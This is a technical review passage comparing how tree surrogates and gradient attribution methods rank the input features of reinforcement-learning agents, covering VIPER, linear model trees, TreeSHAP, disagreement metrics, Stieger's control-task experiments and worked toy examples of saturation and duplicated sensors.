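A PPO network has no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures the difference in log probability between the network's chosen action and its least likely one. This difference is a good substitute for the reward a mistake would lose only if it is largest in the states where mistakes lose the most reward.

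The weighting produces smaller trees. In the video game Pong, with seven named state features, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (splits and leaves) for a perfect score with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

### Shuffling the tree's inputs

Permutation importance ranks a tree's features without using its splits. It shuffles one feature's values and measures how much less often the tree then matches the network. In the CartPole example, shuffling angular velocity lowers the match from 95% to about 70.4%, and shuffling the angle lowers it to about 71.6%. The two features are almost equally important here, though one had nearly twice the impurity importance of the other. Two trees that choose the same actions in every state get the same permutation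 scores on the same data.

This procedure still tests the tree. Shuffling the network's inputs instead gives the network's permutation importance, which can differ from the tree's, as it did for the power-grid agent and its copies.

### TreeSHAP and absent features

A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution to an output over all possible orders of revealing the features. Calculating it requires the output when only some features are known, for every possible subset of the features. The TreeSHAP algorithms use a tree's structure to do this quickly. They also work for ensembles, because the SHAP values for a sum or average of trees are the sum or average of each tree's values.

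*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) describes two ways of handling the absent features. One fills them in with values from other recorded states, regardless of the known features. This can create combinations that never occur, and critics argue that it makes the explanations easy to manipulate. The other follows both branches whenever the tree splits on an absent feature and averages the results, weighted by the number of training states that took each branch. The paper uses this second method and describes it as a convenient approximation to filling in values that are likely given the known ones.

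The choice affects the ranking even in the CartPole example. Take a state in which the pole rotates left and leans left, and let the output be 1 if the tree pushes left and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.45, so the two SHAP values have to add up to 0.55.

| Treatment of absent features | Angular velocity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in from other states | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Follow both branches, tree splits on rotation first | 0.35 | 0.20 |
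| Follow both branches, tree splits on lean first | 0.20 | 0.35 |

In the tree that splits on rotation first, knowing only the rotation gives an output of 0.75, because 450 of the 600 left-rotating states also lean left. Knowing only the lean gives 0.6, because 60% of all states go down the left-rotating branch. But 75% of the states that lean left also rotate left, so the correct conditional figure is also 0.75. The approximation favours whichever feature the tree splits on first. In a large ensemble the split order varies from tree to tree, which should reduce the effect.

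TreeSHAP implementations also differ in accuracy. Li and colleagues found that the numerical error of Linear TreeSHAP, a fast version, could be up to $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm. They also question whether SHAP values are the right basis for ranking features. Suppose the aim is to find a set of features that keeps a prediction high by itself while the remaining features keep it low. They prove that, with more than three features, there are pairs of sets for which no test based on SHAP values can reliably tell which set is better. This worst-case result doesn't show that typical SHAP rankings are poor, but it does mean that accurate SHAP values don't guarantee a good ranking.

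### Linear model trees and the docking ship

An ordinary tree predicts the same output for every state in a leaf. A *linear model tree* fits a separate linear formula in each leaf, so it can follow gradual changes with far fewer leaves. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) fitted such trees to the Q-values of DQN agents. In CartPole, the linear model tree had 658 leaves and a smaller average error than a CART tree with over 55,000.

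Their importance score combines the splits with the formulas. For Q-values, mixing is usually measured by variance, so they add up the variance reduction at each split on a feature. They multiply each reduction by a factor between 1 and 2 that grows with the feature's share of the squared coefficients. In CartPole, pole angle scored 30,542, cart velocity 8,088, cart position 7,172 and pole velocity 2,954. The paper notes that pole angle in first place fits the common understanding of the task. But pole velocity came last, although it came first in the random forest that played CartPole itself. Both results could be right, because they concern different agents.

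Another way to score a linear model tree uses only the formula in the leaf that the current state reaches. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2021), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, took this approach with a PPO agent that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The agent controls the forces and angles of the ship's thrusters. Its nine inputs include the distance to the berth along two axes, the ship's heading and velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The tree runs alongside the network and scores each feature in real time:

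$$I_j = \frac{w_j x_j}{\sum_k |w_k x_k|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient in the current leaf and $x_j$ is its value. Within a leaf, the derivative of the tree's output with respect to $x_j$ is $w_j$. The numerator is therefore input × gradient applied to the surrogate, and the denominator only rescales the scores. Although this kind of explanation comes from a tree, it is much more like a gradient method than like impurity importance.

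It also ignores the splits on the way to the leaf. Imagine a tree that sets a thruster's force from the obstacle's distance and the ship's speed:

- if the obstacle is within 10 metres, the force is −30 + 2 × speed;
- otherwise, the force is 50 + 2 × speed.

The obstacle's distance changes the force by 80 units, but it has no coefficient in either formula, so its score is zero and all the importance is assigned to speed. If a leaf predicts a constant, every feature scores zero there. Impurity importance would probably rank distance first, because the split on it removes most of the variance.

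Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out the splits, which are intuitively relevant. In a follow-up study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021), Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues warn against simply adding the path to the explanation, because trees can contain irrelevant splits.

The score also has the weaknesses of input × gradient. Once the ship had docked, the tree assigned most of the importance to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. The first docking study considers this correct, because those inputs were still changing while the ship's position relative to the berth hardly changed. But that position is also close to zero at the berth, and the score multiplies by the input's value, so the position's score would probably be small there even if the network depended heavily on the position.

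The trees varied in size and accuracy. The errors below are averages for each of the five thruster controls, as a percentage of the control's range:

| Docking tree | Leaves | Depth of leaves | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 681 | 5 to 15 | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Follow-up, free choice of splits | 467 | 3 to 16 | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Follow-up, set order of splits | 312 | 3 to 12 | 1.3% to 2.2% |
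| Follow-up, set order of splits | 100 | 3 to 11 | 1.8% to 2.7% |

The 681-leaf tree could steer the ship itself, and it failed only about 3% more often than the network. In the follow-up, the researchers fixed the order in which the algorithm considered features, starting with the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then the obstacle, then the velocities. The fixed order gave smaller and more accurate trees, but it would also make their impurity importances hard to interpret, since a feature could rank high partly because a person put it first.

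### Distortions in tree importance

A shallow tree can give a feature no importance even though the network uses it. In a version of cart-pole where the cart also had to move to the right, Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with a single split earned the maximum reward. Such a tree gives all the importance to one feature and none to the other three, which it doesn't use. A weaker feature can also disappear because a stronger one carries much of the same information. To guard against this, one can fit trees of several depths and see which features appear as fidelity rises.

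Deep trees have a different problem, a bias toward features with many possible thresholds. CART keeps the best threshold it tries, so these features have more chances to look useful by luck. A contact signal that is always 0 or 1 allows only one split, while a velocity with 1,000 distinct values allows 999. For example, in a group of four states, two with each action, splitting on an unrelated on–off signal that is on in two of the states reduces impurity by 0.17 on average. Splitting on an unrelated continuous reading reduces it by 0.28 on average, because CART can choose among three thresholds. Such lucky reductions are tiny in groups of thousands of states, but deep trees have many small groups. In LunarLander, this could push the leg-contact signals below less useful continuous features. Permutation importance on new states largely avoids the bias, because a lucky split doesn't help predict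 actions in states that weren't used to choose it.

An ordinary tree also has trouble with slanted boundaries, because it tests one feature at a time and has to approximate a slanted line with a staircase. For example, *ReShap* fitted a linear surrogate to a PPO agent for CartPole, and its rule depends on a weighted sum of all four features. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that if each of $d$ features has $B$ possible thresholds, the number of steps needed to approximate such a rule grows at least in proportion to $B^{d-1}$. With four features, doubling $B$ multiplies the number of steps by about eight. Each feature's importance is then a sum over many small splits and depends on where the tree stops growing.

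Small changes in the data can rearrange these splits, as in the CartPole example. Gjærum and colleagues report that their original algorithm was very sensitive to its dataset. The first docking study had repeated data collection and fitting ten times and kept the best tree, which came from the ninth round. Fixing the order of the features made the trees less sensitive to the data. A simple check is to refit the tree on several samples of episodes and report how much the feature ranking changes.

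### Fidelity and good play

People often treat high fidelity as evidence that a surrogate's importances are trustworthy, and good play as evidence of high fidelity. Neither follows. Bastani and colleagues prove an identity that shows why:

$$J_{\text{network}} - J_{\text{tree}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big( V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat{a}_t) \big)\right]$$

The left side is the difference in expected return. On the right, $s_t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ are the states visited and actions taken when the tree controls the agent, while $V$ and $Q$ are the network's true values. The term is zero wherever the tree and the network choose the same action. Otherwise, it is the expected return lost by taking the tree's action, which may be large, trivial, or negative if the tree's action is better.

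In an extreme example from Bastani and colleagues, an agent stands in a row of states. The best plan is to walk left and step down at the end for a large reward, and there is a slightly smaller reward at the far right. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best plan in every state but one and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

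Fidelity alone therefore guarantees very little. Garrido-Merchán shows that the lost return is at most $2R_{\max}\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the worst case, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible one-step reward and $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 99% fidelity, this limit is $200R_{\max}$, which is also the largest possible difference between any two policies, so it rules nothing out. On a small puzzle with a key and a door, a calculation that used the return actually lost through each disagreement was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700.

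Experiments show the same gap. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, built surrogates for agents that play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a surrogate that was a logistic regression rather than a tree matched a PPO agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree surrogate matched a DQN agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the agent.

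Both surrogates also had very little training data. SILVER, the method that Qian and Zhao extended, calculates the SHAP values for each state and groups the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks one state about equally far from both centres. The surrogate learns only from these boundary states, 36 in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner. A model fitted to so few unusual states could easily behave differently from the network in other states, whether better or worse.

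*ReShap*, a follow-up study, fits the surrogates to every state that the agent visits, and the surprising Atari results mostly disappear. The tree for the Road Runner DQN agent now earns 98.9% of the agent's return, and the trees for the PPO and DQN agents in Ms. Pac-Man match their agents' returns almost exactly. But higher fidelity still doesn't guarantee a higher return. In LunarLander, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression but earned far less. A tree with perfect fidelity can also fail to rank features. The tree for the Ms. Pac-Man agent that always took the same action was a single leaf, so it had no splits from which to compute feature importances.

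Liu and colleagues found the gap with Q-values as well. On Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, one of their comparison methods had less than half the average error of their own tree but earned a lower return. They attribute this to the data, which came from all of the agent's training and included many poor early actions. The comparison method fitted all the data equally, while their tree gave more weight to recent play.

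So fidelity and return measure different things about a surrogate. Fidelity is more relevant to feature importance, since a tree that earns a higher return than the network must be acting differently from it. But even if the tree matched the network's action in every recorded state, we still wouldn't know which inputs the network uses to choose those actions.

### The case for tree surrogates

A tree describes the whole policy and keeps the conditions under which a feature matters. Averaging attributions over many states loses those conditions. Part of the *ReShap* tree for a LunarLander PPO agent amounts to a rule to fire the main engine if the lander is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. Someone who knows about landing spacecraft can judge that rule and look for states where it would be a mistake.

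Trees can also represent thresholds directly. If an agent brakes whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, the gradient with respect to distance may be zero at both 5 and 15 metres, and integrated gradients would reflect the change only if their path crossed the threshold. A tree can split at 10 metres, which shows where the threshold is. It can also split on an on–off signal such as leg contact.

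Because a tree consists of explicit rules, software can prove things about it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and used an automatic theorem prover to check whether it could lose. The prover found a case where the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. They added one rule at the top of the tree and proved with a second check that the repaired tree never loses. The check took under five seconds. Garrido-Merchán argues that rules people can read, run and edit are the strongest form of explanation one can extract from a trained policy.

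These advantages depend on the tree's size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but people can't work through a deep tree by hand. A small tree may not be available. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree can't approximate the network well, the extracted policy performs poorly.

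The network that the Pong tree was derived from did not make the tree's mistake, so fixing the tree did not improve the network. The case for a surrogate is therefore strongest when the tree plays well enough to replace the network. Gjærum and colleagues considered replacing their ship-docking network with a tree, since scores calculated from the tree would then describe the controller itself. They kept the network because it docked the ship better than any of their trees.

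## How far do the two rankings differ on the same agent?

The direct evidence on this question is thin. Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from TU Wien, appears to be the only study that ranks the inputs of the same reinforcement-learning agents with both a gradient method and a tree surrogate and sets the two lists side by side. It is the source of the CartPole agents whose cart position came first in one ranking and last in the other:

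| Rank | Tree surrogate | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pole angular velocity | Cart position |
| 2 | Pole angle | Pole angular velocity |
| 3 | Cart velocity | Cart velocity |
| 4 | Cart position | Pole angle |

### Measuring disagreement

The usual measures come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. All but one said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and the measures are based on these comparisons.

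Let $T_k(A)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $A$, ignoring signs. *Top-k feature agreement* is the share of these features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement*, a stricter measure, is the share of the top $k$ places that hold the same feature in both lists. *Sign agreement* is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in both lists and push the output in the same direction.

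Two further measures use the whole order. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

In CartPole, the ranks differ by 1 for angular velocity, 2 for angle, 0 for cart velocity and 3 for cart position. The squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The rankings order only two of the six pairs the same way, with angular velocity above both cart velocity and angle. Sign agreement doesn't apply, because impurity importance is never negative and the global gradient score averages absolute values.

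With only four features, a correlation of −0.4 is weak evidence that the two rankings conflict. Two random orderings would have a correlation that low or lower in 9 out of 24 cases, so the CartPole rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

Top-k feature agreement can instead overstate how similar two rankings are. The two CartPole lists share two of their top three features, but that is the smallest overlap possible when there are only four features to choose from.

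### What happened with supervised models

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models that classified defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Four were gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, input × gradient and integrated gradients. The other two were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling.

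On the defendants' records, which had seven features, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input × gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each in the second. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which had 20 features, and worse again on news text, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. Some of this increase is expected, because two methods have more ways to differ when there are more features to rank.

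The researchers then showed 25 academics and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction. In 68% of responses, participants said that the two mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and input × gradient in only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method was better in general, for instance because its paper was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve the conflicts, and 14% suggested measuring fidelity.

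None of these models was a reinforcement-learning agent, and none of the explanations came from a tree surrogate. The models being explained included random forests and boosted trees, but the gradient methods don't work on those two.

### Stieger's three control tasks

Stieger trained 50 DQN and 50 PPO agents on each of CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander, changing only the random seed. Training stopped early if an agent passed ten evaluation episodes in a row. All 100 CartPole agents did so, as did 66 in LunarLander and 22 in MountainCar. Stieger extracted trees from these successful agents by fitting CART to recorded states and actions, and scored the features by impurity importance.

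The two LunarLander rankings are much closer than the CartPole ones:

| Rank | Tree surrogate | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical velocity | Vertical velocity |
| 2 | Tilt angle | Vertical position |
| 3 | Vertical position | Tilt angle |
| 4 | Angular velocity | Horizontal velocity |
| 5 | Horizontal velocity | Horizontal position |
| 6 | Left leg contact | Angular velocity |
| 7 | Right leg contact | Left leg contact |
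| 8 | Horizontal position | Right leg contact |

The measures can be worked out from the published orders:

| Measure | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature agreement, top 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature agreement, top 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement, all features | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rank correlation | −0.40 | 0.79 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.82 |

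The correlation of 0.79 across LunarLander's eight features is unlikely to be luck, since random orders would reach it less than 2.5% of the time. Yet rank agreement is lower in LunarLander than in CartPole, because it counts only features that hold the same place in both rankings, and most have moved by a place or two. Reported alone, rank agreement would make the methods appear to conflict more in LunarLander. The largest difference there is in horizontal position, which the tree ranks last and the gradient method ranks fifth.

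MountainCar has only two features, the car's position and its velocity. The tree ranked velocity first and the gradient method ranked position first, so the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. But the gradient method scored position only slightly higher than velocity, and both methods gave both features substantial scores.

Surrogate fidelity does not explain the pattern in any simple way. Trees with a maximum depth of five matched the CartPole agents' actions in roughly 86% to 93% of states. The LunarLander trees matched their agents in only about 70% and almost never landed the craft. If the trees used for the rankings were similar to these, the LunarLander trees gave importances closer to the gradient's than the CartPole trees did, despite copying their agents less accurately.

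These rankings apparently pool the DQN and PPO agents, although the two kinds differed. In CartPole, for example, angular velocity was more important for PPO agents than for DQN agents. An engineer with one agent therefore can't learn from the pooled rankings how often the two methods disagree about a single agent.

It is also unclear what the gradient ranking measured. Stieger calls the method input × gradient, but the printed formula for the global score is

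$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial F(x^{(j)})}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This formula averages the plain gradient and leaves out the input. $F$ is defined only as the model's output, which could mean one action's value, the gap between two actions' values or something else.

Leaving out the multiplication by the inputs could change the order, since Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient and input × gradient disagreed strongly. In CartPole, multiplying by the inputs would tend to favour position over angle, as in the published ranking, because position can take much larger values. Position's first place would be more surprising if the calculation left the inputs out. It already surprised Stieger, because earlier work had found position the least important feature. Stieger suggested that the agents may have learned to stay near the centre of the track.

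In one experiment in the thesis, Stieger combined the two methods by changing CART so that a state counted for more in judging a split on a feature if that feature had a large gradient-based attribution in that state. Average fidelity fell slightly, from 80.2% to 79.3%, though it should have risen if the attributions had identified the information a tree needs. The average score across the three tasks fell from 26.6 to 4.4. The one exception was in trees of depth two, where the change raised the share of solved episodes from 1.0% to 2.4%, although the average score still fell.

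### Retraining without the low-ranked features

To find out which ranking was more useful, Stieger trained new agents without the features that each method ranked lowest. If those features are dispensable, the new agents should still learn the task. Another set of agents trained without the features that had the lowest sum of the two importance scores. Stieger left out MountainCar because removing one of its two features would leave very little to learn from.

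In CartPole, each new agent lost one feature:

| Ranking used | Feature removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Cart position | Best, slightly above agents with all four features |
| Sum of both | Cart velocity | Slightly below agents with all four features |
| Input × gradient | Pole angle | Worst: DQN agents failed, PPO agents almost always succeeded |

The tree's ranking was clearly better here, though only the DQN agents performed worse when the gradient ranking was used. The PPO agents could still do the task without the pole's angle, which is surprising because the task is to keep the pole upright.

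In LunarLander, the new agents lost two, three or four features, and the gradient's advice was better each time. With two features removed, the gradient ranking and the summed ranking both gave up the leg contacts, and those agents had the best results of all. The tree ranking gave up the right leg contact and horizontal position. Its agents scored about 0.4 on a scale where 2 would mean that DQN and PPO agents both solved every episode. (The thesis's text lists different pairs at one point. These follow its table of rankings.)

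When three features were removed, the tree ranking gave only slightly worse results than the gradient ranking. When four were removed according to the gradient ranking, the PPO agents still solved 70% of episodes, but the DQN agents solved none. Both kinds of agent failed when the tree ranking was used instead.

In the tree's results, agents without the right leg contact and horizontal position did badly, but agents that also lost the left leg contact did better. So the poor result with two features removed can't simply mean that horizontal position is essential. Perhaps one leg signal is misleading without the other, or training is so erratic that some of these differences are noise.

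Over both tasks, the average shares of solved episodes were:

| Features removed according to | Episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Sum of both rankings | 67.8% |
| Input × gradient | 58.2% |
| Tree surrogate | 45.4% |
| Comparison group ("important features") | 31.4% |

All the differences between these groups were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the gradient's lead over the tree depends on how the two tasks are weighted in the average. Agents guided by the tree solved at least 97% of CartPole episodes. If CartPole made up half of the average, the tree's average would be at least 48%, even with no successful landings. The reported figure is lower, so LunarLander must count for more than half, probably because it supplied three of the four tests. If the four tests count equally and agents guided by the gradient solved about 50% of CartPole episodes, the LunarLander averages are roughly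 28% for the tree and 61% for the gradient. With equal weight for each task, the tree would then lead by about 63% to 55%. The summed ranking would still have the highest average, since it did well in both tasks.

Stieger describes the comparison group in one place as agents trained without the most important features and in another as agents trained with only those features. The first description seems more likely. In LunarLander, removing the gradient's bottom four features leaves its top four, which are also the top four in the summed ranking. PPO agents with those four features solved 70% of episodes, but under the second description the comparison agents would have failed with the same four.

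A larger problem is that retraining tests which inputs a new agent needs in order to learn, while both rankings describe the old agents. Stieger takes the CartPole result as a sign that the gradient ranking "might be flawed", but the result is equally consistent with a correct ranking of networks that had learned to use an input they could have learned without. Retraining is still the right test for someone deciding which sensors to buy for the next agent.

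### A heating and ventilation system with 37 inputs

Stieger also applied both methods to an existing PPO agent that controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning in a simulated office building with four zones. Its 37 inputs include temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, airflow and power use. This time the gradient method was integrated gradients. The tree scores came from two trees of depth six, one for the agent's choice of control strategy and one for its numerical settings, such as target temperatures. The top ten inputs were:

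| Rank | Integrated gradients | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CO₂, zone 2 | CO₂, zone 4 |
| 2 | CO₂, zone 3 | Airflow, zone 3 |
| 3 | CO₂, outdoors | CO₂, outdoors |
| 4 | CO₂, zone 1 | CO₂, zone 3 |
| 5 | CO₂, zone 4 | Temperature, zone 2 |
| 6 | Power use, zone 3 | CO₂, zone 1 |
| 7 | Humidity, zone 2 | Temperature, zone 1 |
| 8 | Day of the week | Heating demand, zone 4 |
| 9 | Power use, zone 2 | Day of the year |
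| 10 | Heating demand, zone 2 | Hour of the day |

Stieger concludes that the methods agree because both rank carbon dioxide highest. That makes sense for an office, where carbon dioxide shows whether people are in the room and therefore whether comfort matters. The agreement on individual sensors is modest, though. The lists share four of their top ten inputs, while two random sets of ten out of 37 would share 2.7 on average. The top fives share three, which is well above chance. But carbon dioxide in zone 2, which integrated gradients ranked first, isn't in the trees' top ten. So the methods agree on what kind of sensor matters, but they would give different answers to someone choosing which zone's sensor to keep.

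The two lists also cover different periods. The integrated gradients were summed over the agent's whole learning process, during which the network was changing. The trees used only the last three years of simulated data, when learning had largely settled.

Stieger then kept the nine most important sensors and replaced every other input with its average value. Stieger had no access to the simulation and so could not retrain the network. The network chose the same control strategy as before in 97% of cases. On average, its temperature setting changed by 0.75 °C and its relative humidity setting by 3.43 percentage points. The share of fresh air changed by 4 percentage points.

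This is a striking result given that more than 70% of the sensors were removed, but it doesn't support one ranking over the other. Stieger does not say which list supplied the nine sensors or compare them with a different nine. The test measured only whether the settings stayed the same, not the building's comfort or energy use.

In the tables, the errors with the reduced sensors are lower on average for temperature, humidity and fresh air than those of the regression tree with all 37 inputs, but they are larger in six of the nine individual settings. The text describes them as consistently lower.

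*How Many Sensors are Necessary?* (Stieger, Stippel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, presents the two methods as ways to find the sensors a ventilation controller needs. Its main result is again a reduction of more than 70%, apparently for the same system, so it adds little independent evidence about how often the rankings differ.

### Indirect comparisons, mostly favourable

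Other studies come close to a direct comparison. Fischer and colleagues compared two attribution methods on their factory-scheduling agent but fitted no tree. Gjærum and colleagues judged their docking trees by how closely the trees matched the network's actions, the ship's path, the forces on it and the rewards, but did not compare the trees' attributions with the network's gradients.

*Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, comes closest to reporting agreement. It uses linear model trees to copy a path-following agent that takes continuous actions and was trained with deep deterministic policy gradient. The trees show how much each input contributed to each action. These contributions "appear comparable" to SHAP explanations, which is encouraging but is not a measurement of how often the two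 agree.

It is also an easier comparison than Stieger's, because a linear model tree's scores work like input × gradient. For a linear function whose features vary independently, a SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. If the averages are near zero, the two scores are almost the same by construction. Impurity importance has no such connection with SHAP, so this agreement doesn't extend to ordinary trees.

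Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, checked whether features that mattered to a tree surrogate also mattered to the network. They turned the screens of 13 Atari games into lists of objects with positions and velocities, and trained trees to copy the agents. They replaced the features of the objects with the highest SHAP values in the surrogate with values from other states, choosing the replacement that most changed the surrogate's prediction. The agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man.

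The networks therefore responded to the objects the trees ranked as important. But the study reports no control in which low-ranked objects were changed by a similar amount, so some of the effect may come from showing the network an unusual screen. It also has no gradient ranking, which might have identified the same objects or better ones.

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study to come close to this comparison. It covers agents that charge and discharge a building's battery. The researchers compared tree surrogates against retraining with one feature removed at a time, and judged the results consistent. They used no gradient method, and they avoided SHAP because they considered attributions unstable for agents that make sequences of decisions.

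For their best agent, the figures bear out the judgement. With all its inputs, the agent earned €568 more than the existing controller. The earnings after retraining were:

| Input removed | Profit relative to existing controller |
|---|---|
| Battery charge level | −€294 |
| Current price | €31 |
| Humidity | €33 |
| Price forecast | €332 |
| Solar generation | €357 |
| Demand forecast | €430 |
| Current demand | €591 |

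The first four inputs in this table are among the five that Butt and colleagues name as the main features in the agent's tree. They did not retrain without the fifth, battery power. However, they chose which inputs to remove partly by looking at the trees, and the results for other agents are erratic. Their PPO agent earned more without the price than with it, and lost over €9,000 without the demand forecast. The table also gives the same profit, €31.03, for two different kinds of agent trained without the price, which may be a copying error. The tree uses inputs that the task requires, but it misses most of what made the network profitable, since it earned only €29 when it controlled the battery.

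## Why can two correct calculations give conflicting rankings?

It is unclear why the two rankings conflict for Stieger's CartPole agents, because several possible causes were present at once. Small artificial policies make it possible to separate these causes, because their formulas show exactly what the agent depends on. Each policy in this section computes a number $f$ from the state and pushes right if $f$ is positive and left otherwise. In a DQN agent, $f$ would be the difference between the two Q-values, and in a PPO agent it would be the difference between the two logits. The trees are CART trees fitted to the resulting actions, and the gradient scores are absolute values averaged over the states the agent visits.

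### Saturation

Take a policy with two unrelated inputs:

$$f = 4\,\mathrm{clip}(10x_1, -1, 1) + x_2$$

The clip function leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces any other number with the nearer limit. An ordinary neural network can compute it exactly with two standard units. Suppose $x_1$ is 0.5 in half the states and −0.5 in the other half, while $x_2$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The clipped term is then always 1 or −1, so $f$ lies either between 3 and 5 or between −5 and −3. The sign of $f$, and therefore the action, depends only on $x_1$.

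| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tree importance | 100% | 0% |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Input × gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 4 | 0.5 |

The tree needs a single split, on $x_1$ at zero. The plain gradient for $x_1$ is zero because the clipped part is flat at both 0.5 and −0.5, so a small change in $x_1$ doesn't change the output. This flatness is called *saturation*. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero.

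Integrated gradients give the same ranking as the tree because the line from 0 to 0.5 crosses the steep part of the function. The slope is 40 over the first fifth of the line and zero over the rest, so it averages 8, and the attribution to $x_1$ is 8 × 0.5 = 4. The ranking depends on the baseline. With a baseline of $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_1$ gets zero attribution in any state where it is also 0.5, and $x_2$ ranks first.

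SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the state, can give either ranking depending on the amount of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies hardly ever reach the steep part, and the average gradient for $x_1$ is about 0.001. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average rises to about 2.7 and $x_1$ ranks first.

The plain gradient still captures a real effect of $x_2$ if the agent samples its actions. When $f$ is the gap between two logits, the probability of pushing right is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. With $x_1$ at 0.5, moving $x_2$ from −1 to 1 raises that probability from 95.3% to 99.3%, which cuts the rate of wrong pushes from 4.7% to 0.7%. This could matter a lot in a task where one wrong push can end the episode.

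A tree fitted to the most probable action cannot reflect this effect, because the most probable action never changes. A tree fitted to sampled actions could reflect it, but only barely, because splitting on $x_1$ reduces impurity by about 0.46, while a further level of splits on $x_2$ reduces it by only about 0.0002.

### A sensor that duplicates another

Now let $f = x_1$, and add an input $x_3$ that equals $x_1$ in every visited state. The network's weights on $x_3$ are all zero. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_3$ in every state, which correctly describes how the network uses each input.

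A split at zero on either $x_1$ or $x_3$ sorts every action perfectly, so the tree software has to break the tie by column order or at random. If it picks $x_3$, that input gets 100% of the importance and $x_1$ gets none. The tree still passes the usual checks, with perfect fidelity on new episodes and the same return as the network. The error would show only if the two inputs stopped predicting the same action, for instance because the $x_3$ sensor failed. The tree would then output wrong actions, while the network would act as before.

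Theories of feature importance often exclude this case. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) assume that no input is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing repeated features or choosing one to represent each group. They need this assumption because their central requirement is that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the output beyond what the other features provide. By that rule, $x_1$ and $x_3$ would both score zero, since each is redundant given the other, even though together they determine every action.

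Inputs that are correlated but not identical cause a milder version of the problem. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulate two inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an output that depends only on the first. A Shapley-based importance measure still gives the second some credit. For a perfect predictor, the first input gets 82% and the second gets 18%, and both shares approach 50% as the correlation approaches 1.

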